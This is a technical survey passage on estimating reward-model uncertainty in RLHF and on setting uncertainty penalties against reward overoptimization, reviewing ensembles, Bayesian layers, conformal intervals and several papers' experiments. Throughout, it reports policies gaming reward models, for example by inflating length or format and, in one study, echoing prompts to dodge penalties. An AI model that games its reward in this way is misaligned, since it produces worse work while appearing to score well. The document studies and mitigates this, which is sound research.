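A full ensemble of $K$ reward models takes $K$ times as much compute to train and run as a single model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for estimating uncertainty from a single reward model for this reason. Other methods keep the ensemble but let its members share most of one network, so that each has only its own small output layer or low-rank adapter (a small set of add-on weights). Dropout uses a single network to score the answer several times, switching off random parts of it each time. But members with more in common are more likely to make the same mistakes.

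Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments are old for this field, but they are still the clearest demonstration of that problem. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences. For summaries of Reddit posts, the middle size averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet in best-of-16 selection, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first more than half the time.

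Ensembles of five reward models did help. With the largest reward models and best-of-N selection, summaries chosen by a single model beat the unoptimized policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a different judge, PaLM 2, they found more overoptimization in the reinforcement learning runs.

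They also found errors that all five members shared. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was almost the same for preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task, while in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Raising $\lambda$ would probably not have prevented any of this, because there was little disagreement among the members to penalize.

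Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect the same of dropout. A novel correct answer avoids the penalty if the members agree on its score, but that score may be too low.

Members that learn from the same labels also share any flaw in those labels. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) gives an example involving process reward models, which score unfinished solutions by the probability that continuing them leads to a correct answer. That probability depends on which model does the continuing. If $q^{\pi_1}$ is the success rate of the model that produced the training labels and $q^{\pi_2}$ that of the current policy, the error of a score $\hat r$ splits into two parts:

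$$\hat r-q^{\pi_2}=(\hat r-q^{\pi_1})+(q^{\pi_1}-q^{\pi_2})$$

Ensemble disagreement reflects only the first part. If the labeling model succeeds from some unusual first step 10% of the time and the current policy succeeds 60% of the time, the ensemble members can all agree on a score near 0.1, which is too low for the current policy.

### A Bayesian last layer

Most reward models end in a linear layer, which computes the score as $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$ from a feature vector $\phi$. A Bayesian last layer replaces the single weight vector $\theta$ with a probability distribution over the weights that fit the data. In the version that *RewardUQ* (2026) tests, the uncertainty is

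$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{\phi(x,y)^\top H^{-1}\phi(x,y)},\qquad H=cI+\sum_i(\phi_i^+-\phi_i^-)(\phi_i^+-\phi_i^-)^\top$$

where $\phi_i^+$ and $\phi_i^-$ belong to the preferred and rejected answers in pair $i$, and a smaller $c$ means more uncertainty before any data arrive. The formula resembles the one for the linear case in offline reinforcement learning, but its sum runs over differences between answers, because comparisons carry information only about differences.

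This estimator requires the least computation. With 4,096 features, $H$ has about 17 million entries, and a developer needs to invert it only once. Each new answer then takes one pass through the reward model and one small matrix calculation.

Because the measure uses differences between paired answers, the uncertainty from a novel feature can stay high however often that feature appears in the data. Let one feature be 1 if a proof uses unusual notation and 0 otherwise, and set $c=1$. If both proofs in every pair use the same notation, the feature's difference is always zero and its contribution to the uncertainty stays at 1, even if thousands of pairs consist of two proofs in the unusual notation. Adding 99 pairs that differ only in notation would reduce the contribution to 0.1. A developer who wants a smaller penalty on unusual answers should therefore collect comparisons between unusual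 answers and ordinary ones.

The formula also doesn't depend on which answer won each comparison, so contradictory labels shrink $u$ as much as consistent ones. As in the linear case, $u$ doesn't reflect anything the features leave out. *RewardUQ* found that estimators built on fixed features did worse than ones that retrain the network when both started from a general-purpose language model. The fixed-feature estimators improved considerably when they started from a model already trained on 26 million preference pairs. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) instead puts a probability distribution over low-rank adapters inside the network, which allows for some uncertainty about the features themselves.

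*RewardUQ* compared this estimator with dropout and two kinds of ensemble, using base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It drew an interval around each score and counted a prediction as confident if the two answers' intervals did not overlap. It ranked estimators higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident wrong ones. The Bayesian layer came first in most settings, but an ensemble of output layers beat it on UltraFeedback, one of the three training datasets. Model size and starting point mattered more than the choice of estimator. *RewardUQ* did not train a policy, so the estimators may rank differently at preventing overoptimization.

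### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply it to reward models and use the interval's width as the uncertainty:

1. They train the reward model to predict several quantiles of the rating an answer would get. With eleven outputs, these would be the 0%, 10%, 20% and further levels up to 100%. The median serves as the score.
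2. They hold back 20% of the training examples for calibration. The quantiles divide the rating scale into segments, which are narrow where the model expects the rating to fall. For each held-back answer, they find the smallest $m$ for which the narrowest block of $m$ adjacent segments contains the actual rating.
3. They choose an $\hat m$ that covers the desired share of these answers. For 90% coverage and 999 calibration answers, it is the 900th smallest value.
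4. For a new answer, the interval is the narrowest block of $\hat m$ adjacent segments.

Scoring takes a single pass through one model, so the method takes much less compute to run than an ensemble. It needs numerical ratings, but much preference data consists of comparisons.

The interval is guaranteed to contain the true rating at least 90% of the time if the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, which roughly means that it comes from the same pool. This is an average over all answers, so coverage could be 95% for the most common nine-tenths of answers and only 45% for the rest. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual answer as the data grow, but only if the learned quantiles become accurate and new answers still come from the calibration distribution. Optimization changes that distribution, and the paper lists severe distribution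 shift among its limitations.

Using the width in a penalty is also a problem because it reflects how much ratings vary for a given kind of answer, rather than how little the model has learned about that kind of answer. If people disagree about a joke, the interval should stay wide however many ratings developers collect. But nothing in the method forces the network to output widely spaced quantiles for an answer unlike anything in the data. A penalty on width may therefore fall on controversial answers and miss novel ones, including those that exploit the reward model.

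Pan and colleagues' results don't resolve this. They took the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in ratings the model explained. On HelpSteer, a set of answers rated for helpfulness, their method explained 54.3%, compared with 39.5% for an ensemble and 52.7% for the best rivals. It also led on the other two datasets. But each method picks its own half, so a method can score well by being confident about easy answers, and the half left out is probably where most novel answers would be. The abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments measure only prediction on existing data.

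Their proposal for using the width is more favorable to novel answers than subtraction. It applies to GRPO, a training method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Pan and colleagues multiply each answer's deviation from the average by

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where the noise term comes from the answer's interval width and the signal term is the remaining variation in the group. An uncertain answer that scores above average still gets reinforced, only less strongly, whereas a subtracted penalty could push it below average. Anyone implementing this should check the conversion from width to noise. The paper divides the full width by the normal quantile $z$, but the full width of a normal interval is $2z$ standard deviations, so the formula doubles the noise and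 shrinks the weights too much.

### Prediction error on typical answers

The "caution" method of Yu and colleagues needs neither labels nor extra reward models. It takes the internal features $T(x,y)$ from the tenth layer of a frozen reward model and trains a second network, $P$, to reproduce them on answers sampled from the base model. The uncertainty is the squared error:

$$u(x,y)=\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

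The error should be small for answers like those in the training data and larger for others. Yu and colleagues trained $P$ on at most 5,000 examples, with 24 GB of GPU memory. Computing $u$ takes about as much compute as computing the reward.

The method works better when the predictor is not too accurate. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture reproduced its features more accurately than simplified predictors did, but best-of-512 accuracy on GSM8K was 78.4% to 80.2% with the copied architecture and 81.3% to 82.2% with the simplified ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to better predictors also reproducing the features of unfamiliar answers, so that prediction error no longer distinguishes those answers from familiar ones.

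The method's main weakness is that the error measures how atypical an answer is, whether or not the reward model misjudges it.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure distance from typical answers more directly. They compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features of the reference model's answers, and use the Mahalanobis distance

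$$\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

for an answer with features $s$. This counts a deviation as larger if typical answers rarely vary in that direction. With four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that GPT-4 had labeled as reward hacking lay far from the typical ones, while other answers from the optimized policies stayed close. So this distance does not grow for everything a policy learns. However, the pattern appeared only in a compressed feature space that Miao and colleagues had trained to discard information irrelevant to preferences. They did not find it in a standard reward model, so a developer can't assume that distances in an existing model's features will work.

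### The caution experiments

Yu and colleagues tested their method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and a small DeBERTa reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They drew N answers per problem, with N up to 512, and compared three ways of choosing one. "Reward only" is ordinary best-of-N, "penalty only" returns the answer with the smallest prediction error regardless of reward, and "both" subtracts the penalty from the reward. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has various difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

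| Benchmark | Reward only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

They also varied the penalty's weight $w$ on GSM8K from 0 (reward only) to 1 (penalty only), after scaling the reward and the prediction error to the same variance. If the combined score is $(1-w)\hat r-wu$, as these endpoints suggest, $w$ corresponds to $\lambda=w/(1-w)$. The last column shows a variant in which the predictor learns to match a random network instead of the reward model's features.

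| Weight $w$ | Equivalent $\lambda$ | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 | Same, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 79.5% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 81.5% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | infinite | 81.3% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

The paper gives its default weight as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. 0.8 is more likely to be correct, since a weight of 0.2 hardly reduced overoptimization in this sweep.

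On GSM8K the reward model still contributed something, because the best weight was below 1. On the other two benchmarks the penalty did better alone. Yu and colleagues argue that the reward model fails on problems much harder than its training data, while the penalty stays stable because it favors familiar patterns. The first half of this explanation is convincing, because reward-only accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell to 1.7%, and adding such a harmful signal to a better one should make the result worse.

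The second half needs more support because it doesn't explain why familiar answers should be correct more often. One possible reason is that the base model's common answers are better than its rare ones. Another is formatting. The GSM8K prompt required the final number to follow a row of hash signs, and many answers didn't do this. According to the paper's appendix, most answers to easier problems contain the correct result, but some don't follow the format, and the penalty filters those out. If the grading counts these answers as wrong, part of the improvement comes from removing misformatted answers, which a one-line program could do.

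The printed examples fit this explanation. Of the six answers shown in the main case study and the appendix on individual uncertainty scores, the three wrong ones lack the hash signs and the three correct ones have them, so we can't tell from them whether the penalty responds to wrong reasoning or to missing punctuation. The 1.7% score on BIG-Bench Hard also suggests a formatting problem, because many of its tasks offer a few fixed options and guessing among them would score far higher. Yu and colleagues could separate the two explanations by discarding all badly formatted answers before comparing the three methods again, but they report no such test.

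None of their tests isolates correct but unusual answers, either. The appendix plots prediction error against reward for individual answers to GSM8K problems and colors each point by whether the answer is right. It doesn't mark which correct answers use a rare method, or count how many of those rank lower because of the penalty. Overall accuracy doesn't show this effect, since one ordinary correct answer among the 512 is enough to solve a problem.

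Their theorem avoids the question through its assumptions. It represents answers as vectors and assumes that the reward model is right about familiar directions and possibly wrong about all others. Under its conditions, the pessimistic rule's shortfall stays bounded as N grows, while the quality of the best available answer keeps rising, so the relative loss goes to zero. But the theorem also assumes that true quality depends only on the familiar directions. Unusual features therefore can't improve an answer, and penalizing them does little harm.

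### A check among correct answers

Before using any of these estimators, a developer can test whether it penalizes novelty itself by checking whether the estimated uncertainty for correct answers rises as the reference model's probability for them falls. The test uses only correct answers because rare answers are often wrong, and a good estimator may rightly assign higher uncertainty to wrong ones.

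The test needs prompts with an exact checker, such as math problems with known results or programming tasks with thorough tests:

1. Sample a few hundred answers per prompt from the reference model and keep the correct ones. Add correct answers from people or stronger models. If the reference model uses some method once in 10,000 attempts, 256 samples have a 97% chance of missing it.
2. Put all the answers into the same format, so that the test doesn't repeat the ambiguity in the caution experiments. Remove answers that reach the right result by faulty reasoning.
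3. Measure how rare each answer is. The probability of the full text is a poor measure on its own, because it falls with every additional word. It is better to compare answers of similar length, or to group answers by method and count how often the reference model uses each one.
4. Compute the rank correlation between rarity and $u$ separately for each prompt, then average over prompts.

The last step treats each prompt separately because best-of-N and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that confidence scores can match average accuracy across many questions and still fail to separate right from wrong answers to a single question. An estimator that is only less certain about hard prompts would look useful in pooled data but would barely change which answer scores highest.

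The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. Here is an invented result for one problem:

| Answers | Share of reference samples | Average $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual method | 60% | 0.2 |
| Correct, rare method | 1% | 0.9 |
| Wrong, common mistake | 30% | 0.3 |
| Wrong, rare mistake | 9% | 1.0 |

To win at $\lambda=1$, an answer that uses the rare correct method has to score more than 0.7 points above the usual correct answer and more than 0.6 points above the common mistake. If the reward model rarely separates right from wrong answers by that much, the penalty will usually discard the rare method. This estimator would still look reasonable when pooled over all answers, with an average $u$ of 0.21 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones.

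A positive correlation can have two causes. The estimator may only be measuring how typical the text is, or the evaluator may really be less reliable on rare answers. In the second case, the estimator is working properly, but the penalty still does harm. To tell the two apart, the developer can add the wrong answers back and compare pairs of equally rare answers, one right and one wrong. If the evaluator misranks pairs with high $u$ more often than pairs with low $u$, then $u$ carries information beyond rarity, and labeling unusual answers would reduce $u$. If not, the penalty mostly duplicates the KL penalty, and a different estimator is worth trying.

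Rarity and uncertainty can also enter a score separately. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model on its own sampled answers and adds a bonus proportional to

$$\Big(1-\frac{n(y)}{M}\Big)\big(1-u(y)\big)$$

where $n(y)$ is how often answer $y$ appears among $M$ samples. An answer that appears twice in 64 samples gets 0.87 if its uncertainty is 0.1, and 0.10 if its uncertainty is 0.9. This rewards rare answers only when $u$ is low, so it depends heavily on an estimator that passes the check. If $u$ is high for every rare answer, the bonus almost disappears for the correct answers it was meant to help.

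Passing the check shows only that the penalty does not disfavor unusual text; the evaluator's average score may still do so. The result also applies only to the kinds of prompt tested. A developer who can run the check only on math but also trains on essays has no direct evidence about essays, where a correct answer is harder to define and the estimator may respond to different features.

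## Setting the strength of the uncertainty penalty

An ensemble gives each answer several scores, which the developer has to combine into one. The strength of the penalty is how much disagreement among the members lowers the combined score.

### Mean, worst case and variance

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of $K$ reward models:

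| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\hat\mu=\frac1K\sum_k\hat r_k$ |
| Worst case | $\min_k \hat r_k$ |
| Variance | $\hat\mu-\lambda\,\hat\sigma^2$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores |

The mean rule ignores disagreement, so a policy can still exploit one member that greatly overrates an answer. The worst-case rule prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. The variance rule is the usual uncertainty penalty with $u$ set to the variance.

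A value of $\lambda$ that works for one reward model may be useless for another. If all scores double, the variances quadruple, and the developer has to halve $\lambda$ to keep the same ranking. With a penalty on the standard deviation, $\lambda$ can stay the same, because the standard deviation doubles along with the scores.

The worst-case rule has no $\lambda$ to tune, which Coste and colleagues count as an advantage, but it becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores for an answer are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of two scores averages $0.56\sigma$ below the mean, the lowest of five $1.16\sigma$, and the lowest of ten $1.54\sigma$. A developer who adds members to get a better estimate therefore also strengthens the penalty.

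Another option is to score each answer by a low quantile of its predicted reward. For a normal distribution, the 10th percentile is $1.28\sigma$ below the mean, so the choice of quantile sets the strength of the penalty. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), where the gold scores came from a 13-billion-parameter reward model, lower quantiles gave higher average gold scores.

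### One formula for all three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the three rules from a single formula. Let $p$ be the distribution of rewards that an answer might deserve, which the ensemble's scores approximate. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a less favorable distribution $Q$, at a cost of $\tau$ times the KL divergence between them. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

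$$\hat r_{\mathrm{pess}}=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

The solution takes three steps:

1. Setting the derivative with respect to $Q$ to zero gives $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\tau}/C$, with $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\tau}]$. The adversary moves probability toward low rewards, and moves more of it when $\tau$ is small.
2. Taking logarithms gives $\log[Q^*(r)/p(r)]=-r/\tau-\log C$. The average of this over $Q^*$ is the KL divergence, $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]/\tau-\log C$.
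3. After substitution, the two terms containing $\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]$ cancel, which leaves

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{pess}}=-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

If $\tau$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything, and the formula gives the mean. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the formula gives the worst case. Between these extremes it expands to

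$$\hat r_{\mathrm{pess}}=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\tau^2}-\cdots$$

where $\kappa_3$ measures skew and is positive if the distribution has a long upper tail. For a normal distribution everything after the variance term vanishes, so the variance rule is exact with $\lambda=1/(2\tau)$.

Hahami and colleagues then set $\tau$ equal to $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. This gives $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ and leaves one setting to tune instead of two. They say they do this for simplicity and that the two coefficients need not be equal. $\tau$ describes how wrong the reward model might be, while $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move, and a developer can be sure of one but not the other.

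The tied value can also be extreme. Coste and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$ in their reinforcement learning runs, which gives $\lambda=50$ under the formula, but the values of $\lambda$ they report are 0.5 and 0.1. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned $\lambda$ may compensate for badly calibrated variances, but they did not test the tied value. It is safer to treat $1/(2\beta)$ as one candidate in a sweep than as a default.

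### Scores below every member's

The variance rule can give an answer a lower score than any member of the ensemble gave it. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, eight of which rate an answer highly while two rate it poorly. With invented scores of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.8 and the variance 0.178:

| $\lambda$ | $\tau$ | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
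| 1 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.98 |

The two rules agree at low strengths, but once $\lambda$ passes 4.5 the variance rule gives a negative score, which no weighting of the ten members' opinions could produce.

The variance rule can pick an answer that no member prefers. Suppose all ten members give a rival answer 0. The rival's variance is zero, so its combined score is 0 at every $\lambda$. Eight members rate the first answer higher than the rival and the other two rate them equally, yet the variance rule picks the rival when $\lambda$ is above 4.5. The exact formula can't do this, because raising any member's score always raises the combined score.

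The variance rule can also lower an answer's score because one member rates it highly. If four members give 0.5 and the fifth gives 1.5, the variance rule at $\lambda=2$ returns 0.3, but it would return 0.5 if all five gave 0.5. When the fifth gives 1.5, the exact formula returns 0.55. The fifth member may be faulty, which is the situation the penalty is meant for, but it may also be the only one that scores an unusual correct answer accurately.

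Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default, because typical ensembles are too small to estimate anything more detailed. With five members, even the variance has a relative error of about 71%. An answer with a true variance of 0.16 will often get an estimate as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.27, so at $\lambda=1$ chance alone can make the scores of two equally uncertain answers differ by 0.2 points. A developer who uses the variance rule can at least stop the score from falling below the lowest score any member gave.

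### The same derivation also gives a bonus

Under the KL-penalized objective, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. When $r$ is uncertain, Hahami and colleagues' Bayesian version averages this exponential over the possible rewards. With $\tau$ again standing for the coefficient, the effective score becomes

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{opt}}=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\tau}\big]$$

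which equals $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\tau)$ for a normal distribution. The exponential grows fastest at high rewards, so the good possibilities count for more than the bad ones. If an answer's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and $\tau=0.5$, the optimistic score is 0.72 and the pessimistic score is 0.28.

The distribution and the size of the correction are the same in both cases, so the sign of the correction depends on what the developer assumes about the evaluator's errors, not on the uncertainty.

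A third option is to make no correction. The training objective is linear in the reward, so if $p$ is accurate, the policy with the highest expected value uses the plain mean. The bonus comes only from a modeling choice in the Bayesian version, which treats $e^{r/\tau}$ as the probability that an answer is "optimal."

A penalty is justified only if the ensemble's mean is too high for the answers that optimization selects. This is often true, because selection by score favors overrated answers, as in the bandit examples. But one of the reward models in Wang and colleagues' experiment scored honest uncertainty below invented details, so it underrated the honest answers.

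A developer can test the assumption by selecting answers with the uncorrected score, keeping the ones the evaluator is unsure about, and having a trusted source rate them. If the evaluator's scores for these answers are too high on average, a penalty is justified, and the average error suggests how large it should be. If the scores are about right or too low, the penalty is likely to do more harm than good.

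### An example with three answers

Even when a penalty is justified on average, no single strength may suit a particular prompt. Suppose the evaluator gives these scores and variances to three answers:

| Answer | Score | Variance | At $\lambda=0.5$ | At $\lambda=1$ | At $\lambda=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, correct | 0.70 | 0.0025 | 0.699 | 0.698 | 0.696 |
| Novel, correct | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
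| Novel, wrong | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The wrong answer wins until its deduction outweighs its lead over the familiar one, which happens at

$$\lambda=\frac{0.90-0.70}{0.16-0.0025}\approx 1.27$$

Above that value the familiar answer wins. The novel correct answer doesn't win at any $\lambda$, because it has the same variance as the novel wrong answer, so the penalty lowers both scores equally and leaves it 0.10 behind. Penalizing the standard deviation instead changes the threshold, but the novel correct answer still loses, as it does under any other rule that uses only the score and the variance and prefers higher scores. Getting a label for either novel answer could separate them.

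If the wrong answer is absent, the novel correct answer wins as long as $\lambda$ is below $0.10/0.1575\approx0.63$. Between 0.63 and 1.27, the penalty pushes the novel correct answer below the familiar one but is still too weak to stop the wrong one. A developer who raises $\lambda$ gradually will therefore lose the novel correct answer before the penalty is strong enough to stop the wrong one.

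How much this matters depends on whether the familiar answer is correct. Here it is, so a strong penalty loses an alternative method, but the selected answer is still right. On a harder prompt, the answer with a score of 0.70 might be a common mistake. Any $\lambda$ above 1.27 would then select that mistake, even though the sample contained a correct answer with a higher score.

During training, an answer that never ranks first doesn't disappear immediately. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=1.5$, the best policy under the objective makes the novel correct answer about 11 times less likely, relative to the familiar one, than it would be without the uncertainty penalty.

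### Early experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues' 2023 study used models that are tiny by current standards, but it shaped much of the later work. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against these ensembles, using either best-of-N with N up to 12,500 or reinforcement learning for 3,000 steps.

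In best-of-N with 44-million-parameter reward models, the mean, worst-case and variance rules all improved the final gold score compared with a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Of the three, only the mean rule still overoptimized with noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and variance rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a weak KL penalty ($\beta=0.01$) eliminated it with no notable loss in gold score. Eliminating overoptimization with a single reward model required $\beta=0.2$, which lowered performance considerably.

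The relevant comparison is with the mean, because averaging helps even without any pessimism. Coste and colleagues report how often each rule's answer had a higher gold score than a single reward model's answer. The table gives these win rates for noisy labels wherever they are available for both rules.

| Optimization | Reward model size | Mean | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
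| Best-of-N | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-N | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Pessimism added 0.4 to 3.6 points in best-of-N and 7 to 8 points in reinforcement learning, so most of the benefit in best-of-N came from averaging, while in reinforcement learning the penalty itself mattered. The worst-case rule did about as well as the variance rule, with 58.3% in the second row and 57.9% in the fourth. But Hahami and colleagues point out that Eisenstein and colleagues found cases where the worst-case rule did worse than the mean, and they attribute these to ensembles that were too small or whose members were too alike.

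Coste and colleagues also varied $\lambda$, found that most reasonable values worked well, and concluded that tuning may be unnecessary. This conclusion is too broad. They measured quality only by gold scores and win rates, averaged over everyday instructions for which familiar answers are usually good. They didn't check whether the penalty removed rare correct answers, and average scores can stay flat across values of $\lambda$ even when it does.

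Their printed samples also show an error that the penalty missed. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with the worst-case rule placed Seattle-Tacoma about 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance rule placed it 70 miles east. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown. Reward models this small probably can't tell one distance from another, so a wrong distance wouldn't make their scores differ.

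### Mixing the worst case with an ordinary score

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, designed an objective specifically to avoid excess caution. They argue that optimizing the worst case alone leads to mediocre performance everywhere and depends too much on which reward models are in the ensemble. Their objective combines it with an ordinary one:

$$J=w\,J_{\text{nominal}}+(1-w)\,J_{\text{worst}}$$

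They trained five output layers on a shared network, each predicting a reward and its own uncertainty. $J_{\text{nominal}}$ uses the reward from the most confident layer, and $J_{\text{worst}}$ uses the lowest reward. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with six values of $w$ and tested it on 16 benchmarks. The table averages their published accuracies over all of these except EQ-Bench, for which the paper gives two different scores for the same starting model.

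| Weight $w$ on the ordinary score | After 200 steps | After 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (worst case only) | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| 0.2 | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| 0.4 | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| 0.6 | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| 0.8 | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| 1 (ordinary score only) | 62.8% | 63.0% |

The starting model averaged 62.8%. After 200 steps, the mixed objectives were ahead of the pure worst-case objective, which fits the idea that pure worst-case training is too cautious. But after 800 steps, the pure worst-case objective was within 0.1 points of the best mixture. On these benchmarks, the caution slowed learning without lowering the final result, although the differences are small.

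Yan and colleagues also compared training on the lowest of the five scores with training on the highest. The lowest did better on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and the highest on three, with one tie. Yan and colleagues suggest that most prompts have several valid answers, so a policy that misses one can still find another, whereas rewarding a wrong direction does lasting harm. This is a good argument for everyday questions, but it doesn't hold for a problem whose only correct solution turns up once in several hundred of the reference model's attempts.

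Part of the benefit may come from a weaker training signal. When Yan and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers, performance fell the most with ordinary random rewards, less with the minimum of several random rewards, and least with a constant reward. The minimum of five standard normal numbers has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single number, so taking the minimum shrinks the differences between answers' scores. A fair comparison between rules should therefore give the scores the same spread or tune $\beta$ separately for each rule.

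### Scaling the pull instead of subtracting

Uncertainty can also strengthen the pull toward the reference model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the score alone and multiply each answer's KL term by its variance:

$$\hat r(x,y)-\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Maximizing the average of this over the policy's answers gives

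$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\exp\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\nu}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}-1\right)$$

where the constant $\nu$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. The paper's own formula omits $\nu$ and the final 1, which is correct only if all answers to a prompt have the same variance. As an answer's variance grows, its probability approaches $1/e$, or 37%, of what it was in the reference model. A subtracted penalty has no such floor and can make an uncertain answer arbitrarily rare. For someone worried about novel correct answers, this is an advantage.

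Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with their method and 80 with the plain method for each of seven pairs of policy and reward model. The two methods' average true rewards were statistically indistinguishable, but results varied less with theirs. With GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward models, the share of policies that ended up worse than the reference model fell from 29% with the plain method to 5% with theirs.

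The other six pairs are weaker evidence. For these pairs, a language model estimated how widely people's ratings of a text would range on a scale of 1 to 100, so the variance measures disagreement between people rather than a lack of data. A range of 20 points has a variance of 33, which makes the pull toward the reference model 33 times as strong as in the plain method. The stronger pull alone could explain much of the reduced variation.

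### When penalties add up

Developers often use several penalties at once, and their combined size can cause trouble even if each seems small. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model to write social media posts. They penalized it for echoing the prompt, repeating itself, producing similar posts, falling into fixed patterns and returning nothing. The paper is only indirect evidence about $\lambda$ because none of these were uncertainty penalties.

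Typical positive rewards were between 0.1 and 0.8, but the penalties could total more than that. The model learned to avoid penalties instead of writing good posts. It first echoed its prompts, then its system instructions, then other familiar text. Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and advise keeping their maximum total below half of a typical positive reward. However, they give 0.85 as the maximum total both before and after the cut, which is inconsistent. They also ran no controlled comparison.

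The proposed limit is also based on the wrong quantity for methods that compare answers to the same prompt. In these methods, the penalty's effect depends on how much it differs between answers relative to how much the rewards differ, so a penalty that is the same for every answer has no effect, however large it is.

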